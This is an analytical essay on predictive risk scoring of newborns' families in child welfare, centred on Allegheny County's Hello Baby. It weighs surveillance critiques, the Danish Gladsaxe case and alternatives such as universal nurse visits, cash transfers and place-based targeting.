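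Replacing an income rule with the model would also barely change the racial mix of the families offered help. Non-white children made up 56% of the model's highest-risk 5%, close to their 54% share of Medicaid births.

But these are weak comparisons. Vaithianathan and colleagues themselves explain that programmes usually combine several conditions because any single one lets in too many families. The Nurse-Family Partnership, an American home-visiting programme, takes only first-time mothers on low incomes who enrol by the 28th week of pregnancy. The team did not test any such combination. Combined rules can also be applied before the birth, whereas Hello Baby's original model scores a family weeks after it.

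The alternative most worth testing is a simple rule based on past contact with CPS. A county could offer its top tier of help to any newborn whose mother has an open case or was the subject of a recent report. Allegheny County already holds these records, and the model relies heavily on them, yet neither the 2020 report nor the 2025 article compares the model with such a rule. If the rule did nearly as well, the county could reach most of the same children without running every family's court, jail and shelter records through a model. The rule would miss every family with no CPS history, the group Dalton most wants to reach. Only a test could show how many of those families the model identifies.

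A short scorecard, which a caseworker or a parent could add up by hand, is a middle option between a single rule and a model with 59 features. MDRC, a research organisation that has worked with the home-visiting programme Child First, notes that programmes can predict outcomes with relatively simple models that use a limited number of measures. Vaithianathan's team tried RiskSlim, which builds such scorecards, but reported only that it offered "minimal additional accuracy" over the method they chose. That suggests a scorecard was no better, but they gave no figures to show whether it was worse, or by how much, which would be more useful to know.

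*Leveraging machine learning for effective child maltreatment prevention* (Ahn, An and colleagues, 2024) had already tested a model against a stronger comparison, a screening tool that a home-visiting programme was using. The study linked birth and CPS records for 132,216 children born between 2011 and 2016 at Orange County, California, hospitals in the programme's network. The model used only the information the existing tool used, so any gain had to come from weighing the same facts better. By age three, 2.7% of the children had a substantiated finding. The 30% of children with the highest model scores included between 75.3% and 84.1% of those with a substantiated finding, compared with 46.2% for the existing tool. A random 30% would have included about 30% of them, so the existing tool was only modestly better than chance.

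This is the best evidence that a model can improve on the methods programmes actually use. To get that benefit, a programme would have to contact the families of the top 30%, about 39,700 children. About 7% of these children later had a finding, compared with about 4% of those the existing tool would have chosen. The study measured only prediction, and the model again predicted a decision by CPS.

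### The claim of sevenfold cost-effectiveness

Vaithianathan and colleagues, two of whom receive county funding, conclude in their 2025 article that a predictive model could be seven times as cost-effective as an indicator of poverty when places are limited. The figure appears to come from the first row of the table, where the model's relative risk for removals (22.24) is 7.3 times that of randomly chosen Medicaid births (3.05).

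That ratio overstates the advantage. Relative risk compares the chosen families with everyone left out, and a good model leaves few removals among those left out, which raises its relative risk. A county deciding how to spend its money needs to know how many children who would otherwise be removed it reaches for each place it fills. In the model's top 5%, 19.9% of children were later removed. For randomly chosen Medicaid births, the published relative risk implies about 136 removals among 2,719 children, or 5.0%. So each place filled using the model reaches about four times as many such children as a place filled at random from Medicaid births, not seven times as many.

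Even the fourfold figure assumes that the help works equally well for both groups. If a service costs c per family and prevents a share e of the removals that would otherwise happen, preventing one removal costs c ÷ (r × e), where r is the removal rate among the families served. Using the model to choose families raises r from 5.0% to 19.9%. If those families are harder to help and e is half as large for them, the advantage shrinks to twofold, and it shrinks further if their more complicated problems cost more to address. If the service prevents no removals, choosing different families cannot make the programme worthwhile.

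The article acknowledges part of this, noting that its claim assumes prevention programmes work for "these extremely high-risk families". It also quotes a 2016 National Academies review that found almost no rigorous evaluation of help for parents with several serious problems at once.

### The current push for predictive models

In 2026 several American organisations have promoted predictive models in child welfare, though mostly for purposes other than offering help. *Recognize* (Brodsky, 2026), a report for the Foundation for Research on Equal Opportunity (FREOPP), a think tank, includes finding families who may benefit from prevention services in its list of uses. But its examples are mainly about screening hotline calls and supervising investigations, and its section on Allegheny County describes the hotline tool and leaves out Hello Baby.

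The most striking result in Brodsky's report is a 23% fall in deaths and near-deaths, along with a fall of about 20% in repeat reports. The PDF attributes these results to Los Angeles County, while FREOPP's web version attributes them to Allegheny County. The PDF links to a presentation by the Los Angeles agency, so the results are probably from Los Angeles. The tool there alerts supervisors to high-risk investigations already under way. Whichever county the figures come from, they are not evidence for using scores to offer help.

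Federal officials are encouraging the same mix of uses. ACF's *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026) lists seven, including hotline screening, quality reviews and matching children with foster carers. All seven are within the child welfare system, and none involves offering help to families nobody has reported. In August the agency awarded $6 million to 10 jurisdictions for predictive modelling. OFA Peer TA's *ACF Awards $6 Million to 10 Jurisdictions* (2026) describes the pilots as a way to identify families who may benefit from "earlier or more targeted support".

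Mathematica, a research firm that does this kind of work for state and county agencies, lists prevention as one use of predictive analytics in *Predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026). Its example, from Arizona, involves choosing groups rather than scoring each family. The firm used predictive modelling and advice from community councils to help the state decide which groups its prevention money should reach, and the state chose newborns exposed to drugs and families experiencing domestic violence.

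## The case that scoring for help extends surveillance

Critics doubt that the offer does almost no harm to families who turn out not to need it, as the argument for scoring requires. In Allegheny County, the department that runs Hello Baby also oversees the office that investigates parents and takes children into foster care. The department searches the records of nearly every newborn's family to find the few it wants to help.

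The political scientist Virginia Eubanks made the best-known version of this argument in *Automating Inequality* (2018), which includes a chapter on the county's hotline tool. Ratner and Elmholdt (2023), in *Algorithmic constructions of risk*, summarise the book as arguing that governments design these systems to save money and increasingly use them to monitor and control poor people. Eubanks argues that the hotline tool confuses "parenting while poor" with "poor parenting".

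The legal scholar Dorothy Roberts goes further in *Torn Apart* (2022), which calls child protection "family policing" and argues for abolishing it. Roberts contends that agencies tie support to supervision and to the threat of losing a child, and that Black families are the most exposed to both. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) calls the use of these models family surveillance. *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (Saxena, Moon and colleagues, 2023) reports that a 2021 ACLU survey found 26 states had considered predictive analytics in child welfare and 11 were using it.

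Eubanks, Roberts and the ACLU were writing mainly about investigations. Richard Wexler, executive director of NCCPR, has made the argument against Hello Baby. Emily Keddell, a social work scholar at the University of Otago, made it against New Zealand's birth score in a 2015 post on the blog Reimagining Social Work.

### Net-widening

The term net-widening comes from criminology. In the 1970s, American police and courts began sending young offenders to counselling and community programmes instead of prosecuting them. The programmes replaced some prosecutions, but researchers noticed that many participants were teenagers whom the police would once have sent home with a warning. These teenagers could now end up in court if they broke a programme's rules.

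Critics expect the same of family scoring. The hotline tool scores only families that someone has reported, while the birth model scores almost every newborn's family. DHS contacts about 2,600 of these newborns' families a year.

Whether those contacts widen the net depends on what would have happened to the families otherwise. By DHS's estimate, about 40% of families in the original top tier already have an open child welfare case, and a navigator who finds them housing or treatment could help them leave the system. For many of the others, the offer is a new contact. In the research data, CPS opened a case within three years for 31% of the children in the top 5%. At that rate, it would open none for about 450 of each year's 656 families, although some of these had a case open at the birth. CPS opened no case for 92% of families scoring 15 to 19. So DHS mostly contacts families that CPS would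 probably have left alone.

Supporters could reply that prevention is meant to reach families CPS was not about to visit, since help would otherwise come too late. The number of new contacts alone therefore can't show whether scoring for help extends surveillance, which depends on whether an offer of help leads to monitoring.

### How an offer of help can lead to monitoring

DHS scans the records before it offers anything, and the roughly 10,500 families a year it doesn't contact get no extra service from the scan. Keddell objects that a state normally restricts people's rights only after they have committed a crime or harmed somebody, but a birth score overrides a parent's privacy because of something the parent might do. Keddell argues that this creates a group of "high risk" people with weaker rights than everyone else. Hello Baby's opt-out partly answers the objection, but only for parents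 who notice it.

The scan also leaves a record. In late 2019, before the programme began, TalkPoverty's *How an Algorithm Meant to Help Parents Could Target Poor Families Instead* reported an assurance from Emily Putnam-Hornstein, one of the model's designers, that scores would not be retained or shared with child services. The 2020 methodology report by Vaithianathan and colleagues gives a slightly different account, in which the county permanently keeps the scoring databases for research and validation, in a part of its data warehouse that only analysts can use.

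Flagging a family creates more records about it. DHS creates a referral before the parent has agreed to anything, and if the parent enrols, staff add an assessment and a plan. A mother who asks for help with her drinking or a violent partner is also telling a county contractor about the problem. If she had scored lower and kept quiet, the county might have no record of it.

According to TalkPoverty, all of Hello Baby's providers are mandated reporters, as is nearly everyone in Pennsylvania who regularly works with children. A visitor who brings diapers may also see an empty fridge or a bruise. TalkPoverty writes that families who take part will "always be haunted by the possibility of coming under investigation".

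If the visits led to more reports, most of the extra scrutiny would fall on families the model had wrongly flagged. Suppose, as an invented example, that all 1,313 families in the wider top tier enrolled and the visits raised each family's chance of a report by two percentage points. That would add about 26 reports a year. The tier's precision is between 12% and 18%, so about 22 of those reports would concern families whose child was never going to be removed. Some of the 26 might still protect a child, since a family can need protection even if no removal follows.

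Vaithianathan and colleagues reply that any such effects are very small, and much smaller than the benefits of prevention. They cite a 2017 review whose title calls surveillance bias "a tempest in a teapot", and say the county trained Healthy Start's staff to recognise abuse so that they wouldn't report families unnecessarily. The developers accept that such effects are possible, but evidence is needed to show how large they are.

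Receiving the service can also reveal a family's score. DHS doesn't give scores to caseworkers, but Putnam-Hornstein told TalkPoverty that a caseworker who learned a family was getting Priority services "could infer the level of risk". The inference would often be right, because the model is the main way into that tier, but it would be wrong for some mothers referred by a hospital nurse. Either way, a parent who accepted help could look more dangerous in a later investigation than one who had refused it.

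Finally, the records from one birth can enter the score for the next. The county's list of 59 features, published in November 2020, includes five that count reports the hotline staff screened out. If a home visitor reports a mother and the hotline staff screen the report out, it still becomes an input when she has another baby. At least 14 of the features have no time limit. Three count reports that named the baby's mother or father as a victim in childhood, so a report about a newborn today could enter the score of that newborn's own children, if the county is still using these features.

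Retraining the model can add to the problem. If home visitors' reports lead to removals and analysts later fit a new model to those removals, the model will seem to confirm that such families were dangerous. If instead the help works and removals fall, the new model could rate the same kinds of families as low risk, and the county may stop offering them help. To avoid both errors, the analysts would have to account for who received the programme when they refit the model.

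### Whether the data are universal

Critics of the hotline tool had objected that much of its data covered only people who used public services. Putnam-Hornstein said the Hello Baby team therefore wanted a model "built around universally available data". Wexler answered that in theory anyone could be in child protection, homelessness and criminal justice records, but "we know who's really going to be in it".

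TalkPoverty agreed with Wexler because a county overview listed jail and juvenile probation records among the data. The fitted model used none of those records, probably because people booked into jail usually have court cases too, so the court records already contained most of the same information.

The rest of the list supports Wexler. Of the 59 features, 36 measure contact with child welfare, the courts, homeless services or public housing, which most well-off parents never deal with. Someone who has never been reported, prosecuted or homeless, and has never lived in public housing, has a zero for all 36.

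Vaithianathan and colleagues define universal data systems as those that are "not explicitly means-tested". Public housing fails that definition because the housing authority admits tenants by income. The WIC feature is borderline because the food programme has an income limit, but the birth certificate records whether each mother received it. Birth records are universal in the ordinary sense, and courts are universal in principle. A homeless shelter is open to anyone, but a better-off woman who leaves her partner can rent a flat instead, and the county will have no record that she left.

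Leaving out Medicaid health records removed a large source of data that covers only poor people. The remaining records are still not even-handed, and the developers don't quite claim that they are. They write in their own report that the criminal justice and child protection systems have "chronically over-surveilled" Black and other minority families. They reply that these families also face more real hardship, and point to the higher death rate among high-scoring children.

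That reply works well against the claim that the scores measure only surveillance, but less well against the claim that they miss trouble in families who deal with fewer agencies. It also doesn't address differences among the officials who make the records. Keddell cites New Zealand figures in which the share of reports that were substantiated ranged from 5% to 48% between offices, so two similar families in different towns could have very different records.

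### Stigma and the charge of blaming the poor

A score could stigmatise parents even if home visitors never reported anyone. According to Keddell, a score gives people "a stigmatised status" and implies that some parents are fundamentally different from others, with a tendency to abuse children "like a hidden gene waiting to trigger an inevitable disease process".

Keddell also thinks New Zealand's model was too inaccurate to justify this, and compares the 48% precision of its top tenth to boarding a plane with a 48% chance of arriving. The comparison is unfair if the model is used to decide which families to offer help, because families in the top tenth were still much more likely than average to be in need. But it is fair if officials use the score to treat a mother as a likely abuser, because it does not help her that her group's average was four times the norm.

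Hello Baby's phone script mentions risk only if the parent keeps asking. This spares most parents from hearing the label, but it also gives them no chance to dispute it.

The charge that scoring turns poverty into a personal failing is partly about how the models work. All 59 of Hello Baby's features describe the baby, the birth, the mother or the father, and none describes rents, wages or the number of childcare places. A model that ranks families within one county can't learn much from conditions that all of them share. If rents doubled everywhere, many more children might enter foster care, but the increase wouldn't help the model tell one family from another. The model would still explain differences between families by the parents' characteristics, such as age, schooling and court cases.

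Saxena and colleagues argue that this directs attention away from the child welfare system as well as from poverty. They analysed caseworkers' notes from an agency in a Midwestern city and found that the system itself put families at risk, because caseworkers over-surveilled parents, who had little say in decisions. Those families were already in the child protection system, so the finding is better evidence about where a report can lead than about a voluntary programme.

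Keddell concludes that officials are asking "the wrong question" by trying to identify future abusers. Keddell would have them reduce the known causes of abuse instead, by cutting poverty, making drug treatment easier to get and giving therapeutic help to children who have been in care.

A factor can predict risk without implying blame, though. Doctors use family history, which patients can't control, to decide whom to screen for heart disease. How the government uses the score matters more than its inputs. Sending a poor mother to a parenting class treats her poverty as a lack of skill, but the government can also help with money. Hello Baby's Priority tier, for example, sometimes pays the rent.

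Choosing families without a model can stigmatise them too. Mishka Terplan, an obstetrician and addiction specialist, told TalkPoverty that staff often screened patients with obvious problems, such as acute addiction, for other needs, while other parents' needs went unnoticed. Terplan, who was not discussing Hello Baby in particular, thinks assessing everyone's social needs at birth would be fairer and less stigmatising. DHS could do this by asking parents instead of searching their records.

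### Gladsaxe

Denmark came close to scoring families nationwide in order to offer them help. The plan began in Gladsaxe, a municipality on the outskirts of Copenhagen, where managers thought they were finding children in difficulty far too late. The project manager told Ratner and Elmholdt that staff could see early signs, such as missed dental appointments, a divorce or a parent's mental illness, but did nothing until the child was eight and somebody sent in a report. The employment office was often the first to know that a long-term unemployed woman was pregnant, but it had no "forward-button" for telling child protection.

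Danish municipalities may not merge records from different welfare services without consent. A national experiment to cut bureaucracy let local authorities ask for exemptions from particular rules, and Gladsaxe asked for one from data protection law. Two other municipalities, Guldborgsund and Ikast-Brande, joined the project.

By November 2018 the team was working with 44 possible risk indicators from nine data sources, covering employment, housing, substance abuse, disability, health, dental care, special education, daycare and earlier contact with child protection. Some of the records existed before the child was born. Like Allegheny County's team, the planners used a child's placement outside the home as a stand-in for maltreatment. The municipality would score every family. A social worker would then look at each flagged case, contact the parents and offer voluntary help.

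The public first heard of the plan in early 2018, when the newspaper Politiken described a version that used points. Alfter (2019) lists some of the points in *Automating Society 2019*.

| Indicator | Points |
|---|---|
| Mental illness | 3,000 |
| Missed doctor's appointment | 1,000 |
| Unemployment | 500 |
| Missed dentist's appointment | 300 |

Divorce counted too. On this scale, an unemployed parent who missed one doctor's appointment and one dentist's appointment would have 1,800 points, while a parent with a mental illness and no other difficulty would have 3,000.

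The story caused an uproar. Single parents joked that they had better not forget a dentist appointment. Danes also learned that kindergartens had stored evaluations of individual children without telling parents, in breach of the law. Alfter (2020) points out in *Automating Society Report 2020* that the reaction was unusual for Denmark, where people trust public institutions and rarely object to surveillance.

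The government wanted to take the model national anyway, as part of its "ghetto plan" against what it called parallel societies. The plan set criteria for labelling a neighbourhood a ghetto, then allowed harsher sentences for crimes there, compulsory daycare for young children and the demolition of whole housing blocks. Within about a year of first being publicised, a tool that Gladsaxe had designed to offer voluntary help was in the same package as these measures. This is a clear example of function creep, and it involved no leak or misconduct by a caseworker.

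In September 2018 the minister responsible was still talking about a law, but by December a spokesman for one of the governing parties said the government had shelved it. Gladsaxe kept working on its algorithm and added statistical data on children who had already received special support. In 2019 the data protection authority refused permission and the work stopped. Ratner and Elmholdt report that the government never granted the exemption. Kristensen (2022), in *Hvorfor Gladsaxemodellen fejlede* ("Why the Gladsaxe model failed"), attributes the closure to the media storm, fading support from national politicians and concern for citizens' trust.

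Alfter wrote in 2019 that the scoring had been extended to all families with children, but Kristensen describes a project that ended while still in development, as do Ratner and Elmholdt, who had the municipality's internal documents. So the Gladsaxe case provides no evidence about whether scoring harms or helps families. It does show how quickly a government can find another use for a family score, and that newspapers, regulators and politicians were able to stop the project.

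The case also bears on the dispute over universal data, which are fairer but extend surveillance to more people. Danish welfare services are free and open to all, and every resident has a single identity number, so the municipality's records covered rich and poor far more evenly than Allegheny County's do. That should have weakened the complaint that the scores single out poor people, but it also meant that almost every parent could imagine being flagged, and opposition spread well beyond the usual campaigners.

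Researchers in Aarhus tried a narrower model, which gave scores from 1 to 10 only to children whom somebody had already reported, using 66 variables that caseworkers could already look up. Critics thought it shared the reasoning behind Gladsaxe's model and challenged its legality, and in June 2022 the researchers decided to test it only on artificial cases. In October 2026 Computerworld's *AI buldrer ind i den kommunale sagsbehandling* (2026) reported that new legislation is bringing AI into municipal casework, and that Marie Pallesgaard Vithen, deputy chair of the Danish social workers' union, has warned about it.

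### Bristol and Hackney

Two English councils got further than Gladsaxe. The London borough of Hackney tried an Early Help Profiling System, built by the company Xantura, which combined records such as school attendance and housing to alert social workers to families who might need support early. Hackney dropped it in 2019, saying the quality of the data varied too much for the alerts to be useful enough.

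Bristol City Council and the local police built the Think Family Database, which covers more than 50,000 families and grew out of a government programme for families with several problems at once. Analysts have used it to predict which children are at risk of sexual exploitation. Schools can see some of its information through an app, including a family's contact with the police and social services. Schools were still using the app in 2023, when The Guardian reported that staff had told the campaign group Fair Trials they kept it secret from parents and thought many parents would be worried by it.

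## The case for help without individual scores

Many people who object to scoring families still want governments to help families early. They would offer help to everyone, to whole neighbourhoods, or by a rule that parents can read and check, such as an income limit. Intensive help is too scarce to give to everyone, but researchers have tested some cheaper kinds, such as a few nurse visits.

### What parents and caseworkers proposed

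For *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (2022), Stapleton, Lee and colleagues held seven online workshops with 35 people who had been through the American child welfare system or worked in it. They asked how agencies should design their predictive models, the main question in earlier studies, and also whether agencies should use them at all. Of the 32 participants who answered a survey, 19 disagreed that current models would lead to better outcomes and 5 agreed.

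Some participants liked the idea of using a model to decide who gets services first. The paper lists five people beside that suggestion: the director of a private agency, a doctoral student, a licensing official, a CPS administrator and a CPS project manager. It describes none of them as an affected parent, although a child welfare agency had investigated two of them.

Nine participants, four of them affected parents, wanted the government to give money directly to communities instead of spending it on CPS services or models. The agency director suggested using data to find the three zip codes with the most CPS involvement, then getting large local companies to create jobs there that pay a living wage. Ten participants objected to models that use zip codes or demographic facts to judge parents. The director's suggestion is compatible with this objection because creating jobs in a zip code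 doesn't require judging any parent who lives there.

Participants also worried about who would provide the help. The agency director said that "people can't ask for help without a report", and a caseworker said that families in contact with more agencies get reported constantly. If they are right, parents might avoid even a universal service run by CPS.

Stapleton and colleagues conclude that agencies shouldn't use predictive models in child welfare at all, which goes further than some of their participants did. They recruited people for their workshops through their own contacts and a parents' organisation, and most participants were Black or Latina women in New York or California. The workshops are a good source of ideas, but they can't show how common the participants' opinions are.

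### Nurse visits for every newborn

Family Connects, a programme of nurse visits that began in Durham, North Carolina, has the strongest trial evidence of any universal offer to new parents. It has spread to 22 states since 2017, according to *Promoting Long-Term Parent and Caregiver Mental Health*. Staff approach every family with a newborn in a given area, regardless of income. If the parents agree, a nurse visits one to three times and asks about 12 parts of the family's life, including childcare, money, safety, drug use and depression.

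The nurse rates each part from 1 to 4. A 1 needs no action, and a 2 means the nurse deals with the problem during the visit, for example by showing a mother how to position her baby for breastfeeding. A 3 leads to a referral to a local service, and a 4, given in fewer than 1% of cases, means an emergency. Staff phone four weeks later to ask whether the referral worked. The programme costs $500 to $700 per birth.

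Family Connects also rates families, but the nurse does it in the parents' home, with their consent, based on what they say and what the nurse sees. The programme offers every family a visit, and the rating determines what further help each family gets. The nurse still enters the ratings in the programme's database.

Researchers at Duke University, where the programme was developed, have run two randomised trials in Durham. In the trial that Goodman, Dodge and colleagues (2021) describe in *Effect of a Universal Postpartum Nurse Home Visiting Program on Child Maltreatment*, nurses offered visits to families whose babies were born on even dates, while families whose babies were born on odd dates got the usual services. The researchers then followed a random sample of both groups, without telling them that the study was about the programme. Dodge, Goodman and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of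 a Community Agency–Administered Nurse Home Visitation Program on Program Use*, repeated the design after a local non-profit had taken over the visits.

| | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Births | 4,777 (2009–2010) | 936 (2014) |
| Offered families who completed the programme | 69% | 62% |
| Children in the follow-up sample | 531 | 316 |
| CPS investigations per 100 children, offered v not offered | 27 v 44 by age five | 10 v 18 by age two |
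| P-value | 0.09 | 0.07 |

Neither result on investigations is statistically significant at the 5% level. But both teams had named investigations as their main outcome in advance, and both found a large drop. Fisher's method, a standard way of pooling independent tests, gives a combined p-value of about 0.04.

The size of the drop is uncertain. Goodman and colleagues report 39% fewer investigations in the first trial, based on raw counts. After adjusting for differences between the groups, such as the slightly larger share of control families on Medicaid, their statistical model gives a confidence interval from 55% fewer investigations to 6% more, which implies a drop of about 31%. Families in the follow-up sample were also more likely to have completed the visits than families in general, so the effect across the whole county may be smaller.

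The first trial has firmer evidence on emergency care. Children in the offered group had 227 emergency visits and overnight hospital stays per 100 children by age five, compared with 338 in the control group (P = 0.001). Goodman, Dodge and colleagues had earlier calculated, in *Randomized controlled trial of Family Connects*, that over the first two years hospital bills fell by $3.17 for each dollar the programme spent. The second trial found no significant overall drop in infants' emergency visits or hospital stays, but mothers in the offered group were in touch with more local services.

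In the first trial, the whole drop in investigations came from children on Medicaid or without insurance, who had 40 investigations per 100 children in the offered group and 67 in the control group. Privately insured children had 5 per 100 in the offered group and 1 in the control group. CPS rarely investigates privately insured families, so visiting them can't prevent many investigations. Goodman and colleagues found no significant difference between subgroups in their tests, and take this as support for visiting everyone.

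A county that cared only about investigations could therefore offer the visits just to families with Medicaid births and lose very little. But it would give up the reduction in emergency care among privately insured children, who used it at half the rate of their control group. It would also turn a universal service into one for poor families, with the stigma that brings.

Other places have decided to visit every family with a newborn. Ohio's version of Family Connects takes families regardless of income or insurance (Hrkman, 2026, *Home visiting program for families with newborns expands to Montgomery County*). New Jersey and Oregon have statewide programmes (DuChene, 2026, *Ideas We Should Steal*).

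### Cash for every new parent

Rx Kids, a programme led by Michigan State University, pays expectant mothers $1,500 during pregnancy and then $500 a month for the baby's first year. There is no income test, and a mother has to prove only that she lives in a participating place and is pregnant or has just given birth. The programme started in January 2024 in Flint, where 59% of children live in poverty, and nearly every eligible mother there has taken the money.

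*Cash Transfers in the Perinatal Period and Child Welfare System Involvement* (Agarwal, Shaefer and colleagues, 2025) examined maltreatment allegations involving babies in Flint. In the three years before the programme, 21.7% of Flint babies were the subject of an allegation within six months of birth, compared with 15.5% of those born in 2024. Over the same period, the figure rose from 19.5% to 20.6% in 21 other Michigan cities with broadly similar poverty and racial mix.

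The researchers weighted those cities so that their combined trend before 2024 matched Flint's, then compared the change in Flint with the change in the weighted group. Flint's rate fell by 7.0 percentage points more (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 12.9), about a third of its earlier level. They calculated the p-value by repeating the analysis as if each comparison city had been the one with the programme, which seldom produced a drop as large as Flint's (P = 0.021).

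Births in Flint rose in 2024, which would lower the rate even if the number of allegations stayed the same, but the number also fell by about 57. JAMA Pediatrics has since published the study, according to Michigan State University's *New Study in JAMA Pediatrics Finds Rx Kids Associated with Significant Reductions*. The university uses "investigations" for the same percentages that the earlier version called "allegations", so it isn't clear whether they include reports that hotline staff screened out.

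This is good evidence that something changed in Flint, but it covers one city and one year of births. Substantiated allegations fell by 1.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Allegations of neglect fell by 3.6 points and other allegations, such as physical abuse, by 3.4. If cash worked only by paying for diapers and rent, the drop should be mostly in neglect. The similar drops fit the researchers' view that money also reduces stress on parents, but they would also fit doctors and nurses in Flint becoming slower to report. One of the researchers, Mona Hanna, directs Rx Kids.

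Child Welfare Monitor's *Child maltreatment deaths raise questions about Michigan's funding priorities* criticises the programme's leaders for implying that cash can greatly reduce maltreatment. The study supports only the weaker claim that allegations declined. Judged only as a way to prevent allegations, the cash is also expensive. Paying $7,500 for each of Flint's 1,065 births in 2024 costs about $8 million, or $140,000 for each allegation avoided in the first six months. By the same calculation, Family Connects spent roughly $3,000 to $4,100 for each investigation avoided by age five, if the raw counts in its first trial are right. But families keep the cash, and the researchers' other work links it to fewer evictions and better birth outcomes, so avoided allegations are only part of the benefit.

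The latest result is reported in *Study credits Rx Kids with deep reduction in neonatal mortality in Flint* (Carmody, 2026). Programme officials say that Flint babies used to be more than twice as likely to die in their first month as babies elsewhere in Michigan, and that the gap had effectively closed in 2025. Flint has only about 1,000 births a year and such deaths are rare, so a few more or fewer would change the rate a lot.

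Rx Kids now operates in more than 60 Michigan communities, but its funding is not secure. Hansen (2026), in *Michigan budget removes dedicated $20M Rx Kids appropriation*, reports that lawmakers moved the money to five other programmes after three years of dedicated state funding. Rx Kids said it could still get state money and a senior House official said it couldn't, according to Erb and Hermani (2026), in *Did Rx Kids lose $20M in Michigan budget deal?*

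### Choosing places instead of people

Rx Kids is universal only within the places it covers. In June 2026 it announced an expansion to one Grand Rapids zip code, 49507, which has a history of environmental health problems (Alonso, 2026, *New Rx Kids expansion will bring cash support to Grand Rapids families*). Offering help by place requires no data about individual families, but it includes some who don't need help and leaves out struggling families outside the boundary.

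Whether this wastes more money than scoring depends on how concentrated need is. Suppose a town has money to help 100 families, and 60 of the 100 families in its poorest neighbourhood need help. Helping the whole neighbourhood reaches those 60. A model beats that only if more than 60 of the families it picks are in need. If collecting data and running the model takes a fifth of the budget, it can pick only 80 families, and 75% of them must be in need just to match the neighbourhood. In general, scoring reaches more families in need when

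(1 − f) × p > r,

where f is the share of the budget spent on scoring, p is the model's precision and r is the share of families in need in the chosen area.

Jacobsen and Kohli (2026) prove a more general result in *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation*. They compare giving aid to the worst-off individuals, to everyone in the worst-off areas, and to people chosen at random. Choosing areas works better than choosing individuals when budgets are small, data are expensive, most people are badly off, inequality between areas is high, or individual need is hard to predict.

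They also considered what others can learn from who gets help. A person who gets an anti-poverty benefit reserved for poor people has, in effect, disclosed being poor. Hello Baby's top tier has the same problem. When help goes to a whole zip code, receiving it reveals only where a person lives. Jacobsen and Kohli show that mathematical privacy guarantees can limit what an allocation reveals about other people, with little downside when the population is large. But these guarantees don't stop the agency itself from searching a family's records.

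The evidence for scoring comes from St. Louis. *Who Pays the RENT?* (Mashiat, Fowler and Das, 2025) compared two ways of choosing which properties outreach workers should visit to warn tenants about eviction and tell them where to get help. Workers could visit every property in the neighbourhoods with the most evictions, or visit properties chosen by a model. High-risk properties were spread widely, even though St. Louis is one of the most segregated cities in the United States, where targeting by neighbourhood should work well. Assuming that a visit cuts the chance of eviction by 30%, a budget big enough to canvass three whole neighbourhoods in St. Louis County would avert 67 evictions if the model chose the properties, compared with 12 under the neighbourhood approach.

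Scoring clearly outperformed knocking on every door because eviction is uncommon. In the county, 24.7% of the properties the model flagged had an eviction, compared with only 0.5% of the others, so most of the effort of knocking on every door was wasted. Removal of a young child is even rarer. About 20% of the families in the top 5% of Hello Baby's risk scores later have a child removed, and no neighbourhood is likely to have a rate close to that.

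If a program offered help to every family in Flint, 59% of the children it reached would be poor, and it wouldn't need to look at anyone's records. Choosing families by where they live therefore works well for relieving a common problem such as poverty, but badly for finding the few families where something terrible will happen. Much of the disagreement about choosing by place is about which of these aims to adopt.

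The St. Louis model also suggests a compromise, because it scored buildings, not people. An outreach worker who knocks on a door because the building scored high has learned nothing about the parents inside.

### Lotteries, waiting lists and rules parents can read

A lottery gives every eligible family the same chance. It needs no data beyond proof of eligibility, and nobody can infer anything about a family from its losing. It wastes a place only when the winner didn't need one, so it works best when most applicants are in need. Jacobsen and Kohli treat it as the fallback when the budget is too small, or privacy rules too strict, for useful targeting. A lottery also produces evidence about whether the help works, because the families who lose are a fair comparison group. We know what the nurse visits achieve from the Durham trials, which were in effect lotteries by birthday.

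Waiting lists are easy to understand but favour parents who hear about a programme early and have time to fill in forms. A mother who becomes homeless in March joins the list behind everyone who applied in January.

Allegheny County has tried a childcare subsidy with an eligibility rule that families can read. It is for parents who earn too much for the state's scheme. Parents apply directly, staff check their income, and no family pays more than 7% of its income. If the money runs out, eligible families go on a waiting list. The *Allegheny Child Care Matters Pilot Program Evaluation Report* reports that 451 children from 314 families enrolled between April 2022 and December 2024. A parent who is turned down can check the reason against a payslip, which no parent could do with a score built from 59 features. But an income limit doesn't distinguish a family that is coping from one in crisis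 on the same wage.

### The queue for childcare

A risk score can't make up for a shortage of subsidised childcare in Allegheny County. According to the pilot's evaluation report, 9,275 children there hold a state subsidy and are enrolled with a provider, while more than 42,000 children aged 11 or under live in families with incomes low enough to qualify. Not all of the 42,000 are eligible and want a place, because parents must also work or study, and some prefer to leave a child with relatives. But even if only half did, there would be more than two children for every subsidised place.

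If the county scored all these families and moved the highest-risk ones to the front of the queue, it would change which 9,275 children got subsidised care but would not add any places. Places are short because care for an infant costs nearly $13,000 a year, the average childcare worker earns less than $30,000, and providers struggle to keep staff.

Two theoretical papers compare the benefits of better prediction with those of more places. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023) defines a prediction-access ratio, which is the benefit of a small increase in places divided by the benefit of an equally small improvement in the model. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) proves that this ratio becomes very large when there are far fewer places than people in need, so adding places helps much more than improving the model.

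Neither paper shows that prediction is worthless. The 2025 paper finds that improving a model helps most when it is very poor or nearly perfect, so going from no information to some can be worth a lot. The ratio also ignores prices, and the 2023 paper explains how to add them. Each year of infant care costs $13,000, whereas a county pays to build a model once and then pays less to run it.

Dropping the models wouldn't shorten the queue much either. Stapleton and colleagues put Allegheny County's payments to its model developers at over $1 million. A million dollars would pay for places for about 77 infants for one year, in a county where tens of thousands of eligible children have no subsidised place. The workshop participants who wanted to give the money to families were right that it would help some of them, but ending the shortage would take far more money than the models cost.

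### Whether universal help is spread too thin

Supporters of targeting reply that universal services spread money thinly and reach the easiest families first. On the first point, offering Family Connects to all of Allegheny County's 13,000 newborns would cost roughly $8 million a year, at about $600 a birth. The same money would buy about $12,000 of help for each of the 656 families in the top 5% of scores. Giving every mother the Rx Kids payments would cost about $98 million.

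*Centering Equity in Evidence‐Informed Decision Making* warns that universal programmes don't guarantee larger benefits for groups at higher risk. In the first Durham trial, emergency care fell by 56% among white families and by 26% among minority families, and Goodman and colleagues can't explain the difference. About a third of families did not complete the visits.

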